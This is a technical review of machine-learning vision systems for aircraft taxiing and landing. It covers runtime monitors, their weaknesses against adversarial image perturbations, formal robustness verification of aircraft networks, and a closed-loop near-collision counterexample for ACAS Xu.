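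| Leaves the taxiway within 10 steps | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Exceeds 35° within 10 steps | 9.6% | 4.5% |

The check roughly halves the overall risk because a failure requires several errors, so small reductions in the chance of each error compound. It is still far from reliable, since the average heading error among images that passed was 6.4°, above the 5° threshold for a wrong estimate.

If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million, which is why Păsăreanu and colleagues find that the system almost never aborts. But consecutive images will often fail together, so a real aircraft with this monitor would stop much more often than the model predicts. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but less so on an active runway.

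### Why the probabilities do not bound an attacker

An attacker who could choose every estimate would need three steps to move the aircraft from the centre of the taxiway to off its edge. The first estimate would falsely place the aircraft heading left, so the controller would turn right. The next two would falsely place it in the centre and heading straight, so the controller would hold its course until the aircraft was past the edge. Exceeding the 35° limit would take only two steps. In the model, the three-step failure has a probability of 0.9% under ordinary conditions but is certain with such an attacker.

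The two figures answer different questions. An entry in the confusion matrix is the share of ordinary images from state *s* that the network *f* happens to misread as *s′*:

$$\alpha(s,s') = \Pr_{x}\,[\,f(x) = s'\,].$$

Against an attacker who can change each image by up to *ε*, the relevant share is that of images for which some permitted change causes the misreading:

$$\alpha_{\text{att}}(s,s') = \Pr_{x}\,[\,f(x+d) = s' \ \text{for some } d \text{ with } \|d\| \le \epsilon\,].$$

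The second share can be close to 100% even where the first is zero, and adding more images only makes the estimate of the first share more precise. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that their images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and their confidence intervals also depend on this assumption. Under attack, the images are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution.

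The monitor does not rule out deliberate attacks. Its patterns come from errors on ordinary images, and an attacker who knows them could look for a perturbation that misleads the network without matching any of them. An attacker who only wants to stop the aircraft could trigger the monitor ten times in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not test the monitor against either attack.

The three-step attack is a worst case in the other direction, since it assumes the attacker can produce any estimate at any time. Julian and colleagues found no successful sequence with changes of up to 0.027 per pixel, although their search could not rule one out. To get a realistic figure, a tester could measure the second share for each pair of states at a stated *ε*, then use the model checker to find the attacker's best move at every step instead of drawing errors at random. This would give a failure probability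 for an attacker of known strength, which could be reported alongside the one for ordinary conditions.

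## Runway detection for landing

A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitor rejects too many images, but an aircraft on final approach has to either land or go around, climbing away to fly another approach.

Large airliners have been able to land automatically since the late 1960s. They can do so only at the biggest airports, because automatic landing requires very expensive radio equipment on the ground (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023, *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*). A camera that finds the runway could make automatic landing possible elsewhere.

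### From corners to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026), the paper on the second version of a public dataset of runway images, describes a system with three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway. A second network locates the runway's four corners in the part of the image inside the box. The last stage calculates the aircraft's position and attitude (its pitch, roll and yaw) without machine learning.

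This calculation relies on knowing where the corners are in the real world. Let *ξ*<sub>k</sub> be the true location of corner *k* and *y*<sub>k</sub> the pixel where the network places it. For any assumed position *p* and attitude *R*, the camera's geometry predicts where the corner should appear. The software looks for the position and attitude that fit all four corners best:

$$\min_{p,R}\; \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big\| y_k - \text{project}(\xi_k, p, R) \big\|^2 .$$

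The four corners of the runway give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude together have six unknowns. Because there are two more coordinates than unknowns, the corners can be checked against each other.

In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) chose runway corners as labels because people can mark them in any image, even a frame from a landing video shot with an unknown camera. They acknowledge that a position calculated from corners is sensitive to small errors.

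### The approach cone

The operational design domain of a landing system includes the positions and attitudes that an aircraft has during a normal approach. The limits on its position are angles, so the permitted region narrows towards the runway like a cone. The first version of LARD, from 2023, and the second define it as follows:

| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the ground | 5.6 km to 150 m before the aiming point | 6 km to 280 m before the threshold |
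| Angle of the approach path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Yaw | up to 10° | up to 24°, or 18.5° near the runway |
| Roll | up to 10° | up to 30° far away, 10° near the runway |

The threshold is the line at the start of the runway, and the aiming point is about 300 metres beyond it. The older cone therefore ends over the runway, where the near corners are already behind the camera. The newer cone ends earlier, and neither includes touchdown. The newer cone allows an aircraft to be up to 314 metres to either side of the centreline at a distance of 6 km, but only 15 metres at a distance of 280 metres.

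Both datasets also require clear daylight, an unobstructed view and a painted row of stripes at the threshold. The original LARD consists mainly of Google Earth images, with 103 frames from real landings. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators.

Training data may not match the defined domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 of the original training images and found only 64% of them inside the cone. Networks can also detect runways when the aircraft is outside the cone. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways whose cone contained the aircraft, and it still found over half of the runways whose cone the aircraft was just outside. A detector trained on both kinds found 95% of those runways.

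### What one pixel is worth

An example scenario in LARD 2.0 specifies a camera with 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a field of view of 60°. Its focal length, measured in pixels, is

$$f = \frac{1024/2}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 887 .$$

Suppose that the software already knows the aircraft's attitude from gyroscopes and that the network places the threshold *e* pixels too far to one side. At distance *D*, the calculated position is then wrong by about

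$$\frac{D\,e}{f} .$$

A vertical error in the image changes the calculated height by the same amount. The software can also estimate the distance from the runway's apparent width. The values in the table are for a runway 45 metres wide.

| | At 6,000 m | At 280 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways or height error per pixel | 6.8 m | 0.32 m |
| Width of the runway in the image | 6.7 pixels | 143 pixels |
| Distance error if the width is wrong by one pixel | about 15%, or 900 m | 0.7%, or 2 m |

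If the software must also estimate yaw from the image, the errors at long range grow. Turning the aircraft moves the whole runway sideways in the image, whereas shifting it sideways moves the near end more than the far end. The software has to tell the two apart by this difference. For a 3 km runway, a one-pixel error in the difference causes an error in sideways position of 20 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres, but still only 0.35 metres at 280 metres.

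Shoouri and colleagues found that a simulated landing system could tolerate errors of up to 6.5 metres sideways, 16% of the height and 15% of the distance over the last 800 metres before the runway threshold. With the LARD 2.0 camera, the sideways limit corresponds to about 7 pixels at 800 metres and 21 pixels at 280 metres. On a 3° path, the aircraft is about 31 metres high at 280 metres, so the height limit is 4.9 metres, or 16 pixels. An error of one pixel is harmless at that range. At 6,000 metres, one pixel corresponds to more than 6.5 metres sideways, but the sideways limit doesn't apply that far out, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s has over a minute to correct its course.

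An error that stays constant in pixels therefore causes a smaller position error as the aircraft descends. If a slightly misaligned camera shifts the runway by 5 pixels, the estimated position is off by 34 metres at 6,000 metres but by only 1.6 metres at 280 metres. False markings painted beside the runway would instead create an offset that is constant in metres, so the error in pixels would grow on its own as the aircraft approaches. An attacker who alters the image digitally would have to increase the pixel error to match, from about 1 pixel to 21 for an offset of 6.5 metres.

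### Flying the approach in a simulator

The tolerances come from a falsification study, a search for cases that violate a stated requirement, like the earlier one on taxiing. Shoouri and colleagues built a complete landing system for a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft, and flew it in the X-Plane simulator towards a runway at Ann Arbor. A detector found the runway, and a conventional image-matching method located its corners by comparing each frame with reference images of the same approach. A controller then steered the simulated aircraft in a closed loop.

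Five requirements for the approach limit forward speed, sideways speed, descent rate, sideways position and height. A program called Breach first added errors to the true position and speed, one quantity at a time, and searched for violations. When camera estimates replaced the true values, their average error was 0.28 metres sideways, 0.69 metres in height and 4.4 metres in distance. Aircraft that started on the correct path met all five requirements.

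The researchers also started the aircraft from a grid of 441 positions up to 10 metres off the path. With perfect position data, the system handled sideways deviations from −6 to 7 metres and vertical ones from −9 to 8 metres. With the camera, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 metres sideways and −7 to 6 metres vertically. The vision system usually failed because the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the image.

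The tests give evidence about how the aircraft flies, but not about the landing itself, because the requirements apply only until the aircraft is 15 feet above the ground. The tests also had no wind. Violating a requirement doesn't necessarily mean a crash, since two real flights that the researchers used for comparison both broke the limits on forward speed.

The sideways requirement is also very loose. It allows

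$$|y| \le (x + 3048)\tan 2^\circ ,$$

where *x* is the distance to the threshold in metres and *y* the distance from the centreline. At the threshold, the aircraft could be 106 metres to one side and still comply. The 6.5-metre tolerance comes from a different requirement, the limit on sideways speed, which larger errors broke by making the controller overreact. It therefore says little about a steady error, which could guide the aircraft smoothly to a point beside the runway.

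Breach tried only five samples at each error size. If one error sequence in five caused a violation, five random samples would find no violation about a third of the time. Breach's search is more directed than random sampling, but the tolerances are still rough estimates rather than proven limits.

### The probability of a missed runway

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated a runway detector's failure rate without simulating any landings. They varied the glide angle from 1° to 7° and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They used X-Plane to draw the runway for each combination and counted a failure when the detector missed it.

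Rendering and testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at untested points. In each round, they chose three points to test: one where the prediction was most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one sampled from the failures most likely to occur in operation. The detector failed 571 of the 999 tests run over 333 rounds.

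The detector's failure rate is much lower than 57%, because the search deliberately looked for failures. To correct for this, let *p*(*x*) be how likely a situation *x* is in operation and *q*(*x*) how likely the sampling was to choose it. Each sampled situation then gets the weight *p*/*q*, and the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

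where *g* is 1 if the statistical model predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. The result was 0.58%. Ordinary random testing would have produced only about six failures in 999 attempts. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true value, but nobody knows the true value for the runway detector.

The estimate depends heavily on *p*. Moss and colleagues assumed that glide angles cluster around 3° and that the need for a detection is greatest close to the runway, falling off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one nautical mile. Distances beyond 3 nautical miles make up a quarter of the route but carry only about 0.3% of the weight, so a detector that missed every runway there would add only about 0.3 percentage points to its failure probability. The weighting is reasonable if misses close to the runway matter more, but it makes 0.58% a weighted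 failure probability rather than the share of images on an approach in which the detector misses the runway.

A single missed detection matters little, so the fraction of images in which the detector misses the runway is not the probability of a failed landing. But misses probably occur in consecutive images, since the glide angle and distance change only slightly from one image to the next.

Both studies used the X-Plane flight simulator, which may limit how far their results apply. Shoouri and colleagues also trained their detector on 450 X-Plane images. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source.

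### Training on attacked images

Neither study used adversarial examples. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) did in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, training a network on pairs of LARD images, one clean and one adversarially perturbed. The training was federated, so several participants each trained on their own images and shared only the changes to the network. The network was first trained on pictures of road lanes, which resemble runways.

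It estimated six quantities for each image: distance, the two path angles, pitch, roll and yaw. Li and colleagues report the error averaged over all six:

| | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacked, average of seven methods | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Best rival model, clean | 22.8% | 31.9% |

The perturbations raised the network's error by only 2 to 3 percentage points, and even with them it did better than the best competing method did on clean images. The competing methods lost more accuracy under attack. However, Li and colleagues used the same attack methods for training and testing, so the results don't show how well the network would handle an attack it wasn't trained on.

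These figures average errors in position and attitude on single images, so readers can't tell which quantity is wrong. A 20% error in distance would exceed the tolerance that Shoouri and colleagues found, but a 20% error in a small yaw angle might be harmless. The figures also don't measure missed runways or failed landings. To find out whether the training makes landings safer, someone would have to connect the network to a controller and fly the approach under attack.

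### Checking the corners against each other

Preflight tests cannot cover every runway and lighting condition, so the aircraft also needs a way to detect errors as they happen. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions and a runtime monitor that uses those estimates.

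For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of probabilities and averages the grid positions, weighted by those probabilities. If it gives one cell a probability of 70% and its right-hand neighbour 30%, it places the corner three-tenths of the way between them. The network can therefore locate corners more precisely than the grid spacing. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the version of the network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a standard output layer.

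The network also outputs a standard deviation *σ* for each coordinate. During training, a coordinate with error *e* incurs a penalty of

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma .$$

The first term becomes large when the network is too confident and *σ* is small, and the second grows when it is too cautious, so the network does best when it outputs a *σ* that matches its typical error. In tests, the predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

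The accuracy figures may be too high for new airports. Valentin and colleagues split the LARD training images at random into training and test sets, so the same runway could appear in both. Dario and colleagues split the same data but kept all images of a runway in the same set, because images of one runway are too similar for a fair test. Valentin and colleagues also cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and shrank it first if the runway didn't fit, so an error of one pixel in the crop can correspond to several in the camera image when the aircraft is close to the runway.

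The monitor adapts a method from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A satellite receiver that picks up more signals than it needs can test whether they all agree on one position. The landing system does the same with the two spare numbers from the corners. It calculates the best-fitting position and attitude, projects the runway's known corners back into the image and measures the remaining differences *r* from the network's corners. It then adds them up relative to the predicted uncertainty:

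$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 .$$

A large *s* means that no plausible position explains all four corners, and the monitor rejects the image. If the network's uncertainties are right, *s* follows a known distribution (chi-squared with two degrees of freedom), and the chance of exceeding a limit *t* on a good image is

$$P(s > t) = e^{-t/2} .$$

A limit of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the rate rises to about one in 120. The system processes at least 30 images a second, so even the lower rate would produce a false alarm about every 33 seconds if errors in successive images were independent.

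To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues simulated a common mistake in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. These cases gave values of *s* clearly separate from those for normal images. The team tested only this type of fault, and how visible it is depends on the camera. With the LARD 2.0 camera and a 3-km runway, a 184-metre error at the far end stays below one pixel throughout the approach. That is within the network's typical uncertainty, so the monitor would probably miss it.

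### Errors that agree with each other

The check can detect only disagreement between corners. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less effective as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated.

A perturbation that shifts all four runway corners by the same number of pixels would go almost unnoticed, because turning the camera changes the image in nearly the same way. It might do little harm, since the software would attribute the shift to yaw or pitch. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a 10-pixel sideways shift would change the estimated yaw by about 0.65° and leave the estimated position almost unchanged. But a controller that steers by the estimated yaw would at first turn the wrong way.

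A perturbation that imitates a sideways displacement is more dangerous. To make the aircraft appear 6.5 metres to the left of its true position at 280 metres, an attacker would need to move the near corners of a 3-km runway 21 pixels to the right and the far corners about 2. The shifted corners fit the false position perfectly, so *s* is no larger than without the attack. The same applies to any other false position, because corners placed where the camera would see them from that position always fit it.

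This can also happen without an attacker. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network locates the corners of the wrong one, the four corners are consistent with one another, but the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

The satellite method works well partly because each signal comes from a different satellite, so most faults affect only one signal. However, the same network estimates all four runway corners from the same image, so whatever causes an error in one corner may also cause errors in the others.

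Taking the attitude from gyroscopes would leave only three unknowns and five spare numbers. This would reveal a uniform shift but not a false position, because the image from a false position is also consistent with the true attitude. Only an independent measurement of position can reveal a false one. Satellite positioning should show that the aircraft is approaching the wrong runway, but a sideways error of a few metres is harder to detect because satellite positioning can be off by a similar amount. Shoouri and colleagues consider satellite positioning too imprecise for landing, especially in height, so they took the height from a barometer, which reduced the average height error to 0.03 metres in the simulator.

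### Watching the conditions, the image and the network

Dario and colleagues compared three types of monitor on a small YOLO detector trained on LARD images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from satellite positioning and gyroscopes, are inside the approach cone. The second checks whether the image resembles the training data in brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. The third checks values just before the detector's output and rejects any outside the range typical of correct detections.

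The detector was tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had never processed before. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, and the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from those three, is the share of accepted images on which the detector was wrong.

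| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly half of the errors. But they also reject so many correct detections that the ones they accept are hardly more reliable than detections without monitoring. With the three monitors, 10.5% of all images had a wrong detection that was accepted, compared with 12.0% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The monitor for the network's values was the most selective, and the other two were barely better than chance at distinguishing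 correct detections from wrong ones.

The monitor for image properties did better at catching errors when Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or brightness to the images. With slight noise, for example, it rejected every image on which the detector was wrong, but it also rejected nearly all the others, so an aircraft with a noisy camera would have almost no runway detection. The monitor was poor at recognising a type of blur that resembles a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, this blur made the detector wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of that.

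They name adversarial examples as a threat that the third monitor should catch, but did not test any. The first monitor can't catch them, because perturbing the image doesn't change the aircraft's position. A faint perturbation would probably also leave brightness and saturation within their usual ranges. That leaves the third monitor, which caught only a fifth of ordinary errors and, like the taxiing monitor, might fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

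### The cost of a go-around

The three monitors together reject 41% of images, so an aircraft that went around after every rejection would hardly ever land. A designer could instead require several rejections in a row. At 30 images a second, ten rejections take a third of a second, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers only 23 metres in that time. But this rule won't prevent false alarms with a lasting cause, such as an aircraft slightly outside the cone or a runway brighter than those in the training data.

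A false alarm is also more serious when the aircraft is closer to the runway. At 6 km, the aircraft is well over a minute away, and the system can wait for better images or hand over to the pilot. At 280 metres, it is four seconds from the threshold and about 31 metres above the ground. A go-around from there uses fuel, delays other traffic and adds the risks of climbing away at low height. The smaller airports for which Shoouri and colleagues designed their system may not have radio guidance as a backup.

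Dario and colleagues did not calculate these costs, but they conclude that their monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. In their results, the three monitors rejected 3.2 correct detections for each wrong one they caught. As a rough comparison, if each rejection led to a go-around, the monitors would be worthwhile only if a wrong detection did more than 3.2 times as much harm, on average, as an unnecessary go-around. An undetected error that leads to a crash does far more harm than that, but many of the errors may be harmless, such as a box that overlaps the runway by 69% instead of 70%. Settling the comparison would require measuring how many of the errors would have affected the landing.

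As in taxiing, an attacker could also trigger the monitor on purpose. That would be easier than faking a consistent position. An aircraft can't go around indefinitely because its fuel is limited.

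## Proofs of robustness for aircraft networks

Testing a network with attacked images cannot rule out that a stronger attack would succeed. In formal verification, a program can prove that the network's output stays acceptable for every image in a stated set, including images nobody has generated. According to *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects such proofs to help developers get neural networks approved, but considers current tools too limited in scale.

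### How a verifier bounds an output

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. For an image *x*<sub>0</sub> and a limit *ε*, a classifier *f* is locally robust if

$$f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

A counterexample is an image within the perturbation limit that the network labels differently from the original. A verifier proves robustness by showing that no counterexample exists. It is sound if it never certifies a network that has a counterexample, and complete if it can decide every case given enough time.

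The verifier can't try the images one by one, so it passes whole ranges of values through the network. A toy network with two pixels shows how. Both pixels have the value 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.7,$$

and gives the correct label as long as *y* is positive. With both pixels between 0.4 and 0.6, *h*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *h*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible *y* therefore seems to be 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the proof fails.

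The network is nevertheless robust. *h*<sub>1</sub> is smallest when both pixels are 0.4, but *h*<sub>2</sub> is largest when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0.6, so the two extremes can't occur together. A more careful verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *x*<sub>2</sub>, *y* equals 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.7. Otherwise, it equals *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.7. In both cases *y* is at least 0.1, which proves that the network is robust.

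Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so exact proofs soon require a lot of computation. Verifiers usually start with loose ranges that are quick to compute, and split into cases only where necessary. If they run out of time, robustness is neither proved nor disproved.

### Objects on the runway

Elboher and colleagues, several of them at Airbus, verified a prototype network that classifies objects filmed from a taxiing aircraft. The images come from a project that recorded video on 400 flights. The researchers cropped a greyscale square of 224 by 224 pixels around each object and shrank it to 32 by 32. The network has about 8,000 neurons of the kind in the toy example and labels each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It labels 85.3% of the test images correctly. Airbus does not plan to use it in a product.

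The researchers tried three perturbations on images whose pixel values apparently ranged from 0 to 1. Noise changes each pixel independently by up to the stated size. Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed average, so a size of 0.5 means a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They tested only the 1,145 images that the network labelled correctly without a perturbation, and allowed the verifier, Marabou, just over six hours per query.

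| Perturbation | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.2% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 21% | 79% | 0.3% |

The rows for noise and brightness leave out another 48 images whose analysis ran out of time.

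For each image, the researchers wanted results for every combination of five noise levels and six brightness levels. They didn't have to verify every combination, because these properties are monotonic. The perturbations allowed at a noise level of 0.1 include all those allowed at 0.05, so a network that is robust at 0.1 is also robust at 0.05, and one that fails at 0.05 also fails at 0.1. The program therefore only had to trace the boundary between robust and non-robust combinations. It called the verifier 13,231 times and deduced the other 59% of the results. For contrast perturbations, it deduced 62%.

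Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, which they find somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. But the comparison is uneven, because a brightness query varies one number, while a noise query varies 1,024 numbers independently and searches for the worst combination. Noise from a camera sensor is random and would rarely come close to that combination. In the simulated taxiing tests with a Cessna, random noise had far less effect than a chosen perturbation of the same size. The noise results are therefore more relevant to an attacker with access to the aircraft's computer than to a poor camera.

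The proofs also treat all wrong labels alike. Mistaking a person for a vehicle counts the same as reporting that nothing is there, although the aircraft might still stop for a vehicle.

### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

A runway detector outputs the edges of a box, which can shift slightly without harm. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a minimum for the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure for detectors, which is the shared area divided by the combined area.

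IBP IoU, also known as VerifIoU, first uses an existing verifier to compute a range for each of the bounding box's four edges that covers every permitted perturbation. It then finds the lowest overlap that any box within those ranges could have.

Suppose the true box is 144 pixels wide and 90 high, roughly the size of a runway 280 metres away in the LARD 2.0 camera. The verifier has shown that every predicted edge stays within 10 pixels of the true one. A simple calculation bounds each area separately. The shared area is at least 124 × 70 = 8,680 pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 164 × 110 = 18,040. The true box covers 12,960, so the overlap is at least

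$$\frac{8{,}680}{12{,}960 + 18{,}040 - 8{,}680} \approx 0.39 .$$

As in the toy network, this combines two extremes that can't occur together, because the smallest shared area belongs to the smallest box. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that moving an edge away from its true position always lowers the overlap, wherever the other edges are. The box with the lowest overlap therefore has each edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the smallest box has the lowest overlap, 8,680/12,960, or 0.67.

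Cohen and colleagues tested a small detector on synthetic images of one airport in Reykjavik, at distances of 0.6 to 2 km, and required an overlap of at least 0.5. With noise of up to 0.0004, the exact calculation certified 97% of the images and the simple one 25%. The exact calculation certified only 28% with noise of up to 0.0008, which is about a fifth of one grey level and less than the rounding error in an ordinary digital image. Detections on the uncertified images may still be stable, because the verifier's ranges for the box edges may be too wide.

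A guaranteed overlap of 0.5 still allows very different errors. The table shows three predicted boxes for the same 45-metre-wide runway. The sideways error assumes the software takes the centre of the box as the centre of the runway.

| Predicted box | Overlap | Sideways error | Runway corners inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels too far right | 0.50 | 15 m | 3 of 4 |
| 20 pixels too far right | 0.76 | 6.3 m | 3 of 4 |
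| Correct sides, twice too tall | 0.50 | 0 m | 4 of 4 |

The simulated landing system of Shoouri and colleagues tolerated a sideways error of up to 6.5 metres. An overlap of 0.5 allows a sideways shift of a third of the runway's width at every distance, which is more than twice that limit.

In the system that LARD 2.0 describes, the box only crops the image for the network that locates the runway's corners. A box that is too tall does little harm there, but a shifted box can cut off a corner unless the designer adds a margin. A requirement for such a system would have to ensure that all four corners stay inside the crop, and a minimum overlap does not ensure this.

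Cohen and colleagues found that their detector was least stable when the aircraft was far away. A brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed overlap to 0.34 on one image of an approach. They leave open how much overlap a landing system should require and at what distance.

### Keypoints on the runway

Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, verified the stage that locates points on the runway. Boeing's prototype finds 16 points: the four corners of the runway, four on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. Software then uses these points to calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and attitude). Other landing systems calculate it from the four corners alone.

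The network produces a separate map of likelihoods for each keypoint, and the software picks the most likely pixel. It has about 1.6 million non-linear elements, roughly 200 times as many as the Airbus classifier. Kouvaros and colleagues tried to prove that none of the 16 keypoints moves by even one pixel. They chose 20 images at random and allowed three hours for each query:

| Perturbation | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
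|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise level at which all 20 proofs succeeded is about 400,000 times smaller than one grey level. Proofs were possible for larger noise only when it was confined to small areas around the keypoints. Noise of 0.01 moved no keypoint when the areas were size 2, presumably in pixels, but no image was robust at size 64.

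Kouvaros and colleagues argue that the counterexamples make errors in the estimated pose likely, because the altered images look the same as the originals. They did not calculate the pose, so the size of those errors is unknown. A keypoint that moves by one pixel counts as a failure, although the other 15 keypoints may keep the pose nearly unchanged. But one pixel is a large distance, because the system shrinks images from 4,000 pixels across to 112, and each remaining pixel spans about 36 of the original ones.

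The property also compares the network's output on a perturbed image only with its output on the original image, not with the correct answer. A proof of robustness can therefore hold even if the network puts a corner in the wrong place on both images.

Cohen and colleagues suggest combining these results with their own. Their detector withstood noise of 0.0002 on every image and the keypoint network withstood 0.00000001, so they take the smaller figure as the limit for the whole system. They call this combination naive, and it does not yet prove the system robust. If the keypoint network worked on a crop, as in their proposed system, even a one-pixel change in the detector's box would shift the whole crop and change many pixel values by far more than either limit.

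### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Networks that take a few numbers as input instead of an image are much easier to verify. One example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Once a second, the system either reports that the way is clear or commands a left or right turn at 1.5° or 3° per second. Its designers calculated the commands in advance and stored them in a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of 1,000.

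Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both. The previous command and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network to use.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual networks with a verifier called Reluplex. One property required the system to command a turn if another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. The property covers a region of inputs, so it is broader than robustness around a single input. But it concerns only one command, and whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of commands and on how the aircraft move in between.

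Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They defined a near collision as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart.

Like Chakraborty and Bansal in their study of taxiing, they worked backwards from failure. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the last command. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations, keeps only those in which they would have given the group's last command, and repeats the process second by second. If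 no earlier situations remain, the system can never reach that group of near collisions. If the chain extends beyond the system's range of about 18.5 km, the program has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

To limit the number of situations, Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs, for example to the nearest 1.5° of heading. The program could then run the networks on every rounded input without analysing their neurons. Any proof therefore applies to a system that rounds its inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed each counterexample on the original system without rounding.

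They usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the protected aircraft flies at 35 m/s, and a much faster one approaches from behind on its left at 335 m/s. They start 18.7 km apart at the same altitude. The published starting values imply that the faster aircraft would have passed behind and then to the right, never closer than about 1.3 km. When it is 16.6 km away, the system commands a right turn. It keeps the slower aircraft turning right, through almost 90° and into the other's path, until the two are 77 metres apart.

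This result doesn't contradict anything proved in 2017, because the property about an aircraft directly ahead doesn't cover one coming from behind. A proof that the command stays the same under small input changes wouldn't have helped either. The command to turn right was wrong for nearly a minute, and robustness would only have meant that slightly different inputs produced the same wrong command.

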